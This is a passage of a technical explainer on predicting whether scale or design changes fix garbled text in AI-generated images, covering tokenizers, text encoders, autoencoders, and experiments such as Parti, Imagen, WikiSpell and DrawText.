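# Predicting which AI model failures scale will fix: the case of text in generated images

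## How an image generator turns words into pictures, and what it means for a failure to be bound to architecture or scale

A text-to-image model is a neural network, or more often several joined together, that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Such systems became widely known in 2021 and 2022. The early ones could produce a convincing picture of a street at dusk in which the letters on the shop signs spelled nothing. Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, noted that the latest release of Stable Diffusion, a freely available generator, still listed "cannot render legible text" as a known limitation. As of 2026, the best models write short signs almost without error.

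Researchers disagreed about how to fix text rendering, which means drawing requested words legibly and correctly spelled inside a generated image. Some blamed particular parts of the design, while others expected larger models to learn spelling along with everything else. Their disagreement is a small, well-documented case of a general forecasting problem, which is to predict whether scale will remove a failure of today's AI systems. Scale means more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), more data and more computing power. If scale won't remove the failure, somebody has to change the design, the content of the data or what the training rewards. A company planning a product faces this question about spelling, and people who work on AI safety face it about much more serious failures.

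### One prompt, four components

In a typical image generator, a prompt such as "a shop door with a sign reading 'OPEN'" passes through a tokenizer, a text encoder, a diffusion network and an autoencoder. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a system of this kind, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor with the same arrangement.

The tokenizer is a fixed procedure that cuts text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. Most tokenizers use a subword method such as byte pair encoding, which starts with the single characters in a large body of text. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain split into several. Liu and colleagues report that 87% of the most common 1% of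 English words are single tokens for T5, a Google language model whose text encoder many image generators use. Suppose that OPEN has its own token, number 4,721. The tokenizer outputs only that number, which doesn't indicate that the word has four letters or starts with an O.

Next, a network called the text encoder turns the tokens into the vectors (lists of numbers) that steer the picture. It first looks up each token's starting vector in a learned table, where row 4,721 holds the one for OPEN. Further layers then adjust each vector according to its neighbours, so the word on a sign ends up with a different vector from the one in "an open field". Liu and colleagues call an encoder of this sort character-blind, because it gets no direct input about a word's letters. A character-aware encoder does get this input, as in ByT5, a relative of T5 that receives OPEN as the raw bytes 79, 80, 69,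 78.

Developers usually take an existing encoder and freeze it, so training the image generator doesn't change it. Early generators used T5 or CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. According to *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), recent ones use large language models, including some that accept images.

The diffusion network does the drawing. During training, a program adds random noise ε to a real image, in an amount that depends on a step number t. The network receives the noisy image z, the step number and the encoded caption c, and its output is an estimate of the noise. Training minimises the average squared error:

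L = average of ‖ε − estimate(z, t, c)‖²

To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes its estimate of the noise a little at a time, over tens or hundreds of steps. It uses the prompt through a mechanism called attention. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which each location in the emerging picture receives its own weighted average of the prompt's vectors. The region that is turning into a sign can thus draw mainly on the vector for OPEN, and the network has to produce four letters in the right order from that one vector.

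Some generators use an autoregressive model instead of diffusion. The model represents a picture as a sequence of discrete codes from a fixed codebook and predicts them one at a time, much as a language model predicts the next word.

Diffusion over every pixel is expensive, and most of the bits in an image encode detail that nobody perceives. Rombach and colleagues therefore ran it in a compressed space. Their autoencoder has an encoding half that shrinks images and a decoding half that expands them again. With a downsampling factor f and C channels, an image of H × W pixels becomes a grid of H/f × W/f cells with C numbers in each. At f = 8 and C = 4, a 512 × 512 picture goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The diffusion network learns to produce such grids, and the decoding half turns the finished grid into pixels. If the sign hangs far down the street and its letters are eight pixels across,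 each letter of OPEN gets roughly one cell, which is to say four numbers. (Not every generator has this component. The models that Liu and colleagues trained worked directly on 64 × 64 pixels.)

### Four kinds of failure

E(A, D, O, C) is the share of requested words that come out wrong on a fixed set of prompts when a developer trains design A on data mix D with objective O and compute C. This assumes the developer splits the compute as well as possible between parameters and quantity of data. Classifying the failure also requires a target error rate T and a compute budget B. Today's system misses the target, so E(A, D, O, C) > T. A prime marks whatever the developer changes.

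| Kind of failure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Scale-bound | E(A, D, O, C′) ≤ T for some C′ ≤ B |
| Architecture-bound | E(A, D, O, C′) > T for every C′ ≤ B, but E(A′, D, O, C′) ≤ T for some C′ ≤ B, where A′ differs from A in one component |
| Data-bound | E(A, D′, O, C) ≤ T, where D′ has different content |
| Objective-bound | E(A, D, O, C′) > T for every C′ ≤ B because of what O rewards, but E(A, D, O′, C′) ≤ T for some C′ ≤ B |

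The objective-bound case is the least intuitive for pictures. If a developer trains a generator on scores from human raters who glance at the composition and never read the signs, more of that training will improve the composition but not the spelling.

The four conditions can overlap. If better captions would fix a failure at the present size, and ten times the compute would also fix it, the failure is both data-bound and scale-bound. People who say a problem "was really about data" have usually shown only that D′ works, not whether C′ would have worked too.

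How much the label depends on T and B is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let the error rate follow the curve

E = 0.02 + 0.38 × (C′/C)^(−0.5)

so that today's system gets 40% of words wrong. To reach 15%, the developer needs about 9 times the compute. To reach 5% takes 160 times. With a budget of 100 times today's compute, the same failure in the same system is scale-bound for someone who can live with 15%, and for someone who needs 5% it is a candidate for the architecture-bound label. Raise the budget to 1,000 times and it is scale-bound for both. At a target of 1% no budget helps, because the curve never goes below 0.02. That constant is the error floor, the rate that a given design approaches but does not go below however far it is scaled. Forecasters estimate floors by fitting such curves to smaller models.

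The phrase "a given design" leaves open whether the autoencoder's compression setting counts as architecture or scale. It makes more sense to count it as part of A, though this is a convention. Going from 4 channels to 16 increases a number, as scaling usually does, but it also changes what the diffusion network has to learn. Enlarging the diffusion network while keeping the old autoencoder never adds those channels.

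A failure can also have several causes at once. Suppose a word comes out right only if the text encoder supplies usable spelling, the diffusion network draws the letters properly and the autoencoder keeps them legible, with independent failure rates of 20%, 10% and 5%. The overall error rate is 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 32%. A perfect text encoder would lower it to 14.5%. That meets a target of 15%, so by that standard the failure is architecture-bound and lies in the encoder. Reaching 10% would require improving more than one component. Something like this mixture occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues saw spellings such as "fighted" for "fought" only with character-blind encoders, but they saw dropped and merged letters with every encoder they tried.

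Since so much hangs on T and B, a quantity is often more use than a label. The scale equivalent of a fix is the factor k at which the unchanged design catches up with the changed one:

E(A, D, O, kC) = E(A′, D, O, C)

On the invented curve, a redesign that cuts the error rate from 40% to 5% has a scale equivalent of 160. A developer who quadruples compute every year would reach the same error rate without the redesign in a little under four years. The scale equivalent rises to about 1,400 for a redesign that reaches 3%, and there is no finite equivalent for one that reaches 2%, the curve's floor. Scale equivalents can also be measured in parameters. In a text-only spelling test, Liu and colleagues found that character-aware encoders did about as well in English as a character-blind model with more than 100 times as many parameters. That figure is rough because the models also differed in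 their training and in how the researchers prepared them for the test.

### Information hidden and information destroyed

Whether a component permanently limits a model or only delays its progress depends largely on what it does to the information passing through it. The tokenizer is harmless in principle, even though it seems to discard spelling. Token 4,721 stands only for OPEN, so its number determines the spelling. A table of 50,000 tokens and their letters would fit in a file smaller than most phone photographs. In information theory terms, there is zero uncertainty about the spelling Y given the token Z.

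The tokenizer makes that information awkward to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced a way to measure this. For a family V of predictors, such as all linear ones, the usable information that Z carries about Y is the drop in uncertainty about Y that the best predictor in V achieves when it receives Z. A representation can hold a great deal of total information about Y but very little that V can use (*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, 2026). Later processing can't raise the total information, but it can raise the usable information. A richer family V can also raise the usable information, and a bigger or longer-trained network is roughly a richer family.

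So hiding the spelling makes it slower to learn. The network has to learn each token's letters separately, because the letters behind token 4,721 give no hint of those behind the token for CLOSED. Liu and colleagues suspected that captioned images are an inefficient way to learn spellings, since each token would have to appear, written out, in some training picture. Very large language models nevertheless infer most English spellings from text alone. A more efficient method is to give the network the letters directly. The developers of LongCat-Image tokenize anything inside quotation marks character by character, so their generator would receive OPEN as four tokens, and they found that text rendering then needed less data and trained faster. This is what one would expect if the tokenizer had slowed learning rather than prevented it.

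The claim holds for English, with some exceptions, but it can fail for other scripts. A tokenizer that lower-cases its input discards the capitals in OPEN, and one whose vocabulary lacks a script may replace every character of that script with the same "unknown" token.

Autoencoders can destroy information outright, and for discrete codes one can prove it by counting. *InsightTok* (2026) measures the capacity of such a code in bits per pixel: the number of tokens per image, times the base-2 logarithm of the codebook size, divided by the number of pixels. A 256 × 256 picture in 256 tokens, with a codebook of 16,384 entries, comes to 3,584 bits in total. The same picture has room for 2,601 letters at five pixels square, and that many random capitals carry about 12,200 bits. Different pages must then share the same code, and no decoder, of any size, can tell them apart. (Real English is more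 predictable than random capitals, which helps a decoder, though it also makes fluent wrong words possible.)

The counting argument is less clean for continuous grids, so researchers measure the loss with a round trip. They compress a real image, expand it and check whether the text is still legible. The diffusion network learns only from compressed real images, so at its best it produces grids like those, and the decoding half blurs them in the same way. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, therefore call reconstruction quality an upper bound on what the whole generator can achieve. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TokBench*, ran the round trip on 6,000 images containing 76,126 pieces of text that a text-recognition program could read in the originals. The table gives the percentage that the program still read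 exactly right afterwards. The first row shows the effect of resizing the image without an autoencoder, and the other rows show the results for the autoencoders of three well-known generators.

| Autoencoder | Small text, 256 px | Large text, 256 px | Small text, 1,024 px | Large text, 1,024 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 86 | 98 | 95 | 99 |
| SD-XL | 7 | 71 | 31 | 96 |
| SD-3.5 | 36 | 93 | 75 | 99 |
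| FLUX.1-dev | 51 | 95 | 84 | 99 |

The floor therefore depends on the size of the letters. The SD-XL autoencoder can't reproduce small print legibly at 256 pixels, whatever diffusion network it is paired with. It preserves large letters at 1,024 pixels 96% of the time, so a generator that uses it and garbles half of its large OPEN signs must have another source of error.

*Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test that uses about 3,000 crops of dense documents. A program reads the text in each crop before and after an autoencoder encodes and decodes it, and the score measures how closely the two readings agree, with 1 as a perfect match. Conventional autoencoders scored between 0.07 and 0.96. Much of the variation follows the number of values kept per pixel, C/f². At f = 16, a model with 16 channels scored 0.15, and two with 128 channels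 scored above 0.95.

Capacity does not fully determine the score, though. Three autoencoders with identical settings (f = 32, C = 128) scored 0.36, 0.57 and 0.71. Two models built on image-recognition networks scored only 0.04 and 0.05, even though they keep 768 numbers for every 16 × 16 patch, as many as the patch has colour values, and could in principle preserve all the information. A round-trip score measures what one particular decoder recovers, so a low score does not prove that the rest of the information was lost. Proving that would require training much stronger decoders on the same compressed images and finding that they fail too.

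The two groups also differ on what improves an autoencoder's reproduction of text, and the evidence for design is better controlled than the evidence for data. Wu and colleagues raised overall reading accuracy from 3% to 26% by going from f = 16 to f = 8, but only from 26.0% to 27.5% by adding 230,000 text-rich images to the training set. Zhang and colleagues credit their lead at f = 32 to text-rich data. They used far more of it than Wu and colleagues did, but also changed the architecture and the training loss, so their comparison with rival models cannot isolate the effect of the data.

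An autoencoder that preserves more detail tends to make the diffusion network's task harder to learn. Rombach and colleagues trained diffusion models at compression factors from 1 to 32, with the same number of parameters and training steps for each, and tracked general image quality. At factors of 1 and 2, training was slow because the network had to learn all the fine detail itself. At 32, quality stopped improving after comparatively few steps, which they attributed to information lost in the autoencoder. The number of channels involves the same tradeoff. Esser and colleagues found that 16 channels reconstruct images much better than 4 but give the diffusion network a harder prediction task, and that the 16-channel version gained more as the network grew. A developer with little compute may therefore be better off with an autoencoder that preserves less detail.

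## 2021 to mid-2022: garbled signs and two competing explanations

In April 2022 the AI company OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, an image generator that could draw a convincing sign but not the requested words on it. For the prompt "A sign that says deep learning", it produced signs without coherent text. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) published these samples in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* as a limitation of their own system. They suggested two causes, one in CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, and the other in the tokenizer.

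### The CLIP explanation and the tokenizer explanation

Unlike most generators, DALL-E 2 first turns the caption into an image embedding, a single vector of the kind CLIP can compute for any picture. A network called the prior takes the caption and predicts the embedding of a picture that would fit it. A diffusion network, the decoder, then generates a picture from that embedding.

Ramesh and colleagues thought that the embedding might not record spelling precisely. It has enough room to do so, since one version of their prior compresses it into 319 numbers with 1,024 possible values each, or 3,190 bits, and thirteen random letters and spaces need only about 62. But CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and the gist of a sign is usually enough for that. CLIP does respond to written words, and it classified a photograph of an apple with "iPod" written on it as an iPod with 99.98%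 probability, but recognising a word takes less precision than reproducing it.

The decoder also received the caption directly. Ramesh and colleagues had hoped this would supply information that CLIP misses, such as which colour belongs to which object, but it helped little. The tokenizer was the obstacle to spelling. It split the caption into byte pair encoding tokens, and the network would need to have seen each token written out in a training picture to learn how to spell it.

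These explanations lead to different predictions. If the CLIP embedding is the bottleneck, the failure is architecture-bound. Enlarging the decoder should do little, and a generator of the same size without the embedding should write both common and rare words better. If the tokenizer is the cause, words like OPEN, which appear in many photographs, should come out right long before words that rarely appear on signs, and a generator that receives individual letters should need far fewer training examples.

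Read strictly, the tokenizer explanation predicts only that a larger network trained on the same pictures can't learn spellings that never appear in them. It does not predict that a large model will fail at "deep learning", since both words are common.

### Parti: the same design at four sizes

Two months later Google researchers published a comparison that looked like evidence for scale. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu et al., 2022) described Parti, an autoregressive model that represents a 256 × 256 picture as 1,024 codes. Parti doesn't generate images from a CLIP embedding, but it has the tokenizer problem because its text vocabulary is made of 16,000 subword pieces. Liu and colleagues later classed it as character-blind, along with DALL-E 2.

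The researchers trained Parti at four sizes, using the same data and the same image tokenizer (the component that turns pictures into codes). The last column gives the FID, a standard measure of how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Text encoder layers | Image decoder layers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 12 | 12 | 14.10 |
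| 750 million | 12 | 36 | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 12 | 36 | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 16 | 64 | 7.23 |

Two prompts in the side-by-side comparison involved text on a sign. One described a kangaroo in front of the Sydney Opera House with a sign reading "Welcome Friends!", and the other described a green sign reading "Very Deep Learning" at the edge of the Grand Canyon. Only the 20-billion-parameter model wrote the text on both signs correctly.

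General image quality, as measured by FID, had almost stopped improving by 3 billion parameters, the size at which the models began to spell correctly. Further scaling therefore improved text more than the FID scores would have led a reader to expect.

Yu and colleagues also showed human raters pairs of images from the two largest models, for more than 1,600 varied prompts. Five people judged each pair. Most raters judged the larger model's image the better match to the prompt in 62.7% of cases, and the more realistic one in 56.8%. Prompts that tested writing and symbols were among those with the largest gains in matching.

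So a subword tokenizer doesn't prevent a generator from writing short phrases, but that doesn't make the tokenizer explanation false. Parti's training went through about 3.7 billion examples (450,000 steps of 8,192 each). If one picture in a thousand contained legible writing that its caption repeated, that would be 3.7 million pictures, or about 230 for every piece in the vocabulary, with far more for common pieces than for rare ones. The spellings of "welcome" and "friends" were almost certainly in the data, and a larger network could learn them despite the tokenizer.

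### How much the Parti comparison can bear

There are only two prompts, and both use common English words, so they can't show whether errors concentrate on rare words. Knowing that would distinguish a tokenizer problem from a general shortage of capacity. One showcase image contains an invented word, "Toaday", as the title of a newspaper for a frog to read. But the researchers chose that image for its quality, so it shows only that such a success is possible.

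The images in the size comparison were not hand-picked, but each was the best of 16. For every prompt Parti generated 16 images, and a separate network called CoCa ranked them by how well they matched the text. Let p be the chance that a single image has the right spelling. A perfect ranking network would find a correct image with probability

1 − (1 − p)^16

At p = 2% this comes to 28%, and at p = 15% to 93%. A model could therefore look as though it had mastered signs while misspelling 85% of them. The procedure also makes gradual progress look sudden. All four sizes had the same help, so the order of the models is probably right, but nobody can read an error rate off the pictures. (CoCa itself may overlook a wrong letter, in which case the ranking helped less than this.)

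A rater may have chosen the larger model's image because the kangaroo looked better, or because its sign had one wrong letter rather than three, so the preference figure isn't a spelling score either. The two models may also have differed in more than size. The researchers gave the 20-billion-parameter model a text encoder pretrained on language and captions, and they don't state clearly whether the 3-billion-parameter model had one. This probably matters little, since in a separate test at 3 billion parameters they found that the pretrained encoder didn't significantly improve image quality.

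The largest model still made mistakes. Yu and colleagues called its text rendering "hit-or-miss" and reported that a few wrong characters were common even for simple prompts. Errors increased with the complexity of the scene. They also listed many other remaining failures, including counting and negation. In the notation of the previous section, the comparison suggests that E falls as C grows, but it does not give a value of E at any size.

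### Imagen: enlarging the text encoder

A different Google team had reported in May 2022 that enlarging a generator's text encoder helped considerably more than enlarging its diffusion network, though both helped. The team's system, Imagen, uses a frozen T5 text encoder with 4.6 billion parameters. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) kept the diffusion network at 300 million parameters and tried five sizes of T5, from Small to XXL. Separately, they enlarged the diffusion network from 300 million to 2 billion parameters. Enlarging the encoder also took little extra computation, because the developers could compute the frozen encoder's output once and store it.

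This result is weak evidence about spelling. The researchers measured FID and the CLIP score, which is CLIP's rating of how well a picture fits its caption, on captions of everyday photographs, which seldom ask for writing. If CLIP represents spelling poorly, a wrong letter would also barely change the CLIP score. The encoders covered a much wider range of sizes than the diffusion networks did, so the comparison doesn't establish which of the two improves results more per added parameter.

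In a second, more relevant experiment, Saharia and colleagues trained two generators with diffusion networks of 1 billion parameters, one with T5-XXL and one with CLIP's text encoder. They compared the generators on DrawBench, about 200 prompts in 11 categories. One category is text, with prompts such as "A storefront with 'Deep Learning' written on it." For each category, 25 raters chose between sets of eight images. In all 11 categories, including text, they preferred the T5-XXL generator's images for how well they matched the prompt.

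Both encoders receive subword tokens rather than individual letters, so tokenization alone can't explain the difference. The difference fits the suspicion that CLIP's representations capture spelling poorly, but it is weak support for two reasons. T5-XXL is also far larger than CLIP's text encoder, and this generator used CLIP's vectors for the caption, whereas DALL-E 2 used a predicted embedding of the whole picture.

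Imagen also beat DALL-E 2, and text was among the categories with the widest margins, but the two systems differ in too many ways for this result to settle much. For example, both first draw a 64 × 64 picture and then enlarge it, but only Imagen's enlarging networks receive the caption. In a picture 64 pixels wide, the thirteen characters of "deep learning" on a single line each get fewer than five pixels of width. Without the caption, a network has to infer the letters from those few pixels.

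Researchers still disagree about how much a large encoder contributes. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026), Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues replaced each word's vector with the average of its vectors from unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. This removes the information the vector carried about the rest of the prompt, yet three recent generators still produced images of about the same quality. But *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that scores on GenEval, a test of objects, colours, counts and positions, kept rising as the encoder grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although the generators were not yet fully trained.

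Neither result settles the question for spelling. The averaged vectors still represent particular words, so they keep whatever the encoder captures about those words' letters, and GenEval doesn't test text in images.

### A hobbyist's generator that received letters

More than three months before DALL-E 2 appeared, a much smaller model could already write text in images. A blogger who uses the pseudonym nostalgebraist built it for Frank, the blogger's text-generating bot on the social network Tumblr. Frank sometimes wrote transcripts of images that didn't exist, and the model was meant to draw those images. According to nostalgebraist's *frank’s image generation model, explained*, the feature went live three days after OpenAI released an earlier generator, GLIDE, in December 2021. Nostalgebraist published the explanation a week after the feature went live.

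It was a diffusion model with a text encoder that took single characters as input. Its training data was about 169,000 images from Tumblr and 407,000 synthetic images of text on plain backgrounds, a tiny fraction of Parti's. It generated images at 128 × 128 pixels, and a second network enlarged them to 256 × 256.

The model showed that drawing arbitrary requested text doesn't take billions of parameters or billions of pictures. It is less clear why the model worked, because the switch from byte pair encoding to characters came with other changes, and nostalgebraist wrote only that it "might have helped". Better representing the positions of characters within a line made a dramatic difference, after which the model spelled a five-line test prompt exactly right in two of four samples. Resolution also mattered, since the same approach produced legible words at 64 × 64 pixels but gibberish at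 256 × 256.

The training data were also unusual. Each caption was a transcript of the writing in the picture, so the captions taught the model little about anything else, and it mostly failed to draw recognisable faces or objects. It still misspelled words, and the bot generated several images per request, ran text recognition on them and kept the closest match. Changes to the design, the data and the selection of outputs all contributed, but the account doesn't show how much each one did.

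Before turning to diffusion, nostalgebraist had trained a model of the same general type as Parti, which predicts a grid of image codes, and got only "hieroglyphics". The grid was a plausible cause, because a letter can fall anywhere relative to it, so the model has to learn many different codes for the same letter in every size and font. But nostalgebraist also suspected a shortage of data and compute. Parti, a much larger model, faced the same obstacle with its grid of 8 × 8 pixel cells, yet it rendered "Welcome Friends!" six months later.

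### What a forecaster could have predicted in June 2022

The safest prediction was that larger generators would soon write short signs in common English words correctly most of the time, even with subword tokenizers. Parti had moved in that direction as it grew, with its design and data unchanged. Subword tokenizers hide spelling but don't destroy the information, which was another reason to expect the trend to continue. Someone who had declared the failure permanent after reading about DALL-E 2 should have changed their mind by the end of June.

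It was also reasonable to expect, with less confidence, that giving models direct access to letters would let them produce legible text at a smaller scale. Ramesh and colleagues had proposed a mechanism and the hobby model's results were encouraging, but there was no controlled comparison until December 2022.

Researchers could not predict when, or at what model size, image models would spell reliably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Parti misspelled 60% of signs at 3 billion parameters and 30% at 20 billion. If the error rate follows a power law with no floor, reaching 5% would take about 2.7 trillion parameters. If the 20-billion-parameter model misspelled 15% instead, about 90 billion would be enough. The published evidence was compatible with both scenarios.

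Long passages needed a separate, more cautious forecast. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each word right, it will render a three-word sign correctly in 86% of images and a fifty-word notice in 8%. Forecasters also had reason to be cautious about rare words, because of the tokenizer, and about crowded scenes, because Yu and colleagues had seen errors increase with complexity.

A small experiment would have narrowed this down. Someone with access to the four Parti models could have prompted each one for several hundred words, from very common to invented, generated one image per word instead of picking the best of several, and counted the wrong letters. Outside forecasters could not run it because Google had released neither Parti nor Imagen.

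## December 2022: a controlled test of text encoders that see letters

In December 2022, Liu and colleagues at Google published the controlled comparison that had been missing. They trained image generators that differed only in their text encoders, some of which received letters directly. They also tested the encoders without generating images, to find out how much spelling information an image network could get from their output.

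### WikiSpell: spelling without pictures

The text-only test, WikiSpell, takes its words from the online dictionary Wiktionary. A model receives a word such as "elephant" and has to write it with a space between letters, as "e l e p h a n t". An answer counts only if every letter is right.

The researchers counted how often each word occurs in mC4, a large collection of web pages, and formed five groups: the most common 1% of words, those ranked 1–10%, 10–20% and 20–30%, and the rarest half, which includes words that never occurred in it. They drew 1,000 test words from each group. For training, they chose another 10,000 words that didn't overlap with the test words, half from the rarest group and half in proportion to their frequency.

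*Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) had earlier tested only the learned table of tokens' starting vectors. It found that the tables of two language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, held enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary. Unlike that test, WikiSpell can include words that the tokenizer splits. It also measures the whole encoder's output, which is what an image generator receives.

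T5 and ByT5, a related model that reads bytes, each have an encoder and a decoder that writes text from the encoder's vectors. In the main experiment, the researchers froze the encoder and trained only the decoder to spell, which made the decoder's task much like that of a diffusion network that has to draw a word. They also tested PaLM, a far larger Google language model that uses subword tokens, by putting 20 examples in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of English words spelled correctly.

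| Model | Parameters | Direct letter input | Commonest 1% | 10–20% group | Rarest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 250 million | no | 14 | 35 | 29 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | no | 66 | 73 | 65 |
| ByT5-Base | 582 million | yes | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| ByT5-XXL | 13 billion | yes | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | no | 84 | 70 | 69 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | no | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | no | 100 | 99 | 99 |

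Imagen used T5-XXL as its text encoder. T5-XXL misspelled a third of the most common English words even in plain text, so it is not surprising that the signs in Imagen's pictures had mistakes.

### Why T5 had trouble with common words

T5-Base did worst on the most common words, although language models usually do best on the words that appear most often in their training data. This happened because of how T5's tokenizer splits words. It breaks less common words into pieces that recur in the practice words, so the decoder can learn to spell those pieces. The most common words are mostly single tokens, which the decoder never practices spelling because test words are kept out of the practice set.

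Liu and colleagues checked this by training the encoder as well as the decoder. T5-XXL's accuracy rose from 65% to 90% on the rarest words but only from 66% to 68% on the most common, so training on some tokens taught the model almost nothing about the letters in others.

The smaller models complicate this account a little. With the encoder unfrozen, T5-Base went from 14% to 36% on the most common words and T5-Large from 12% to 46%. Only 13% of those words consist of more than one token, so part of the gain must have come from whole-word tokens. Most likely, the small encoders already contained some spelling information, but little of it reached their output before the extra training. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports a similar unevenness in newer language models, where a token's starting vector supplies its first letter but the later letters depend on information that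 higher layers assemble.

Whole-word tokens don't have to remain the hardest, either. PaLM at 8 billion parameters did better on the most common words (84%) than on any other group (62% to 71%). Common tokens appear in many contexts that hint at their letters, and PaLM apparently learned more from those hints than T5 did.

### How much scale the letters were worth

ByT5-Base's score of 97% on the most common words falls between PaLM's scores at 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. If PaLM's error rate follows a power law between those sizes, it would reach 97% at about 27 billion parameters, 47 times as many as ByT5-Base has. On the rarest half of words, ByT5-Base tied with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which is 107 times as large. At this level of accuracy, direct letter input had about the same effect as increasing the number of parameters by a factor of roughly 50 to 100.

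The factor is much larger for a stricter target of at least 99% in every frequency group. ByT5-Base reached that target once the researchers trained its encoder too. PaLM reached it only at 540 billion parameters, more than 900 times as many as ByT5-Base has. There was no PaLM model between 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the true factor might be smaller.

Sources disagree on the size of ByT5-Base. Liu and colleagues give it 300 million parameters, but *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the model, lists 582 million for Base and 300 million for the next size down. Using the smaller figure would roughly double all these factors.

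The comparison is also rough for more serious reasons. ByT5's decoder was trained on 10,000 or 1,000 words (the paper gives both figures), while PaLM had only 20 examples, and similar training might have helped a small PaLM considerably. But PaLM had the advantage of learning mostly from English text, which made up only 6% of ByT5's training. Parameter count is also a poor measure of computation here, because English has about four bytes per T5 token, so ByT5 processes about four times as many units for the same sentence. Measured by computation per sentence, the range of 50 to 100 shrinks to roughly 12 to 27.

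A better-matched comparison uses mT5, the multilingual version of T5. Xue and colleagues derived ByT5 from mT5, keeping the same training corpus and the same total number of parameters at each size. With frozen encoders, mT5-Base spelled 7% of English words correctly and ByT5-Base 98%, averaged over all frequency groups. The largest mT5, 22 times the size of the Base models, reached only 71%. The match isn't perfect, since ByT5 also has an encoder three times as deep as its decoder, was trained to fill longer gaps in text, and was trained on about a quarter as much text. Vocabulary tables also take up 66% of mT5-Base's parameters, while ByT5 uses almost all of that capacity for its layers. Still, this is decent evidence for a scale equivalent above 22.

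The T5 and mT5 results alone could easily have misled a forecaster. Extending the trend between the two largest mT5 models implies that a model would need about 17 trillion parameters to reach 98% accuracy in English. T5's accuracy on the rarest words rose only from 64% to 65% between its two largest sizes, which looks like an error floor. But PaLM, which also uses subword tokens, reached 97% at 62 billion parameters, so the apparent floor came from something in how T5 was built, trained or tested, not from the subword tokenizer alone.

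PaLM did not spell equally well in every language. At 540 billion parameters, it spelled 98% of Chinese words and 99% of Finnish words correctly, but only 89% of Arabic words and 63% of Thai words. ByT5-Base scored 99% on Thai. Liu and colleagues attribute PaLM's lower scores to the small amount of Arabic and Thai text in its training data, so increasing the amount of Thai text may be the useful kind of scaling for Thai.

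### The "spelling miracle"

Liu and colleagues called PaLM's near-perfect English spelling the "spelling miracle", because the model had to infer a token's letters from the contexts in which the token appeared. They listed possible sources of this knowledge on the web, including pronunciation guides, alphabetical lists, typing errors and words spelled out with dashes, but tested none of them.

In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small language models on altered text to find out how they learn which letters a token contains. They trained a classifier to tell from a token's vector whether the token contained a given letter, a task on which guessing scores 50%. When the language models were trained on ordinary web text, the classifier scored 66.7%. The score fell to 53.8% when each vocabulary item was replaced with a fixed random string,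 which leaves grammar and meaning intact but breaks the link between what a word means and how it looks. Much of the models' knowledge of letters therefore depends on regularities such as shared endings and word families.

They also scrambled every letter at random, and the score was still 58.2%, although no English spelling was left to learn. The tokenizer's merge rules affect which tokens can appear next to each other, and a model can learn something about the letters from those patterns. When they removed the patterns in a version of the experiment with a purpose-built tokenizer, the score fell from 62.4% to 50.1%.

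Knowledge acquired in this way is patchy. In *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025) tested whether models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters could tell if a word contains a given string. Overall scores rose with size, from 0.62 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For simple words, the largest model scored 0.97 on the first letter but only 0.77 on single letters in the middle. In words with prefixes or suffixes, it recognised meaningful parts better than arbitrary strings. *The Strawberry Problem* (2025) concludes that learning about letters is not fundamentally different from learning commonsense facts. An image generator that relies on an encoder with such patchy knowledge would probably write misspelled words whose parts still make sense.

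### DrawText: the same encoders inside image generators

For the image experiment, Liu and colleagues largely followed Imagen's training procedure but trained only the first stage, which generates images of 64 × 64 pixels. They trained five generators on the public dataset Laion-400M for 500,000 steps each, keeping the text encoders frozen. Two generators used T5 encoders (XL and XXL), two used ByT5 encoders (XL and XXL), and one combined T5-XXL with ByT5-Small.

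The collection contained many images from which a model could learn spelling. In a random sample of 100 images, about 71 contained text, and in around 60% that text matched the caption at least partly. If such examples were enough to make up for a character-blind encoder, the T5 generators should have done well.

The researchers then built a benchmark called DrawText. Its spelling part takes 100 words from each WikiSpell frequency group and inserts each word into the same prompt, which asks for a sign with the word written on it. Each generator produced four images for each of the 500 prompts, and a text-recognition program read all 2,000. An image counted as correct only if the whole word was right, ignoring capitalization. Unlike the Parti comparison, which showed the best of 16 images per prompt, this procedure gives an error rate for single images.

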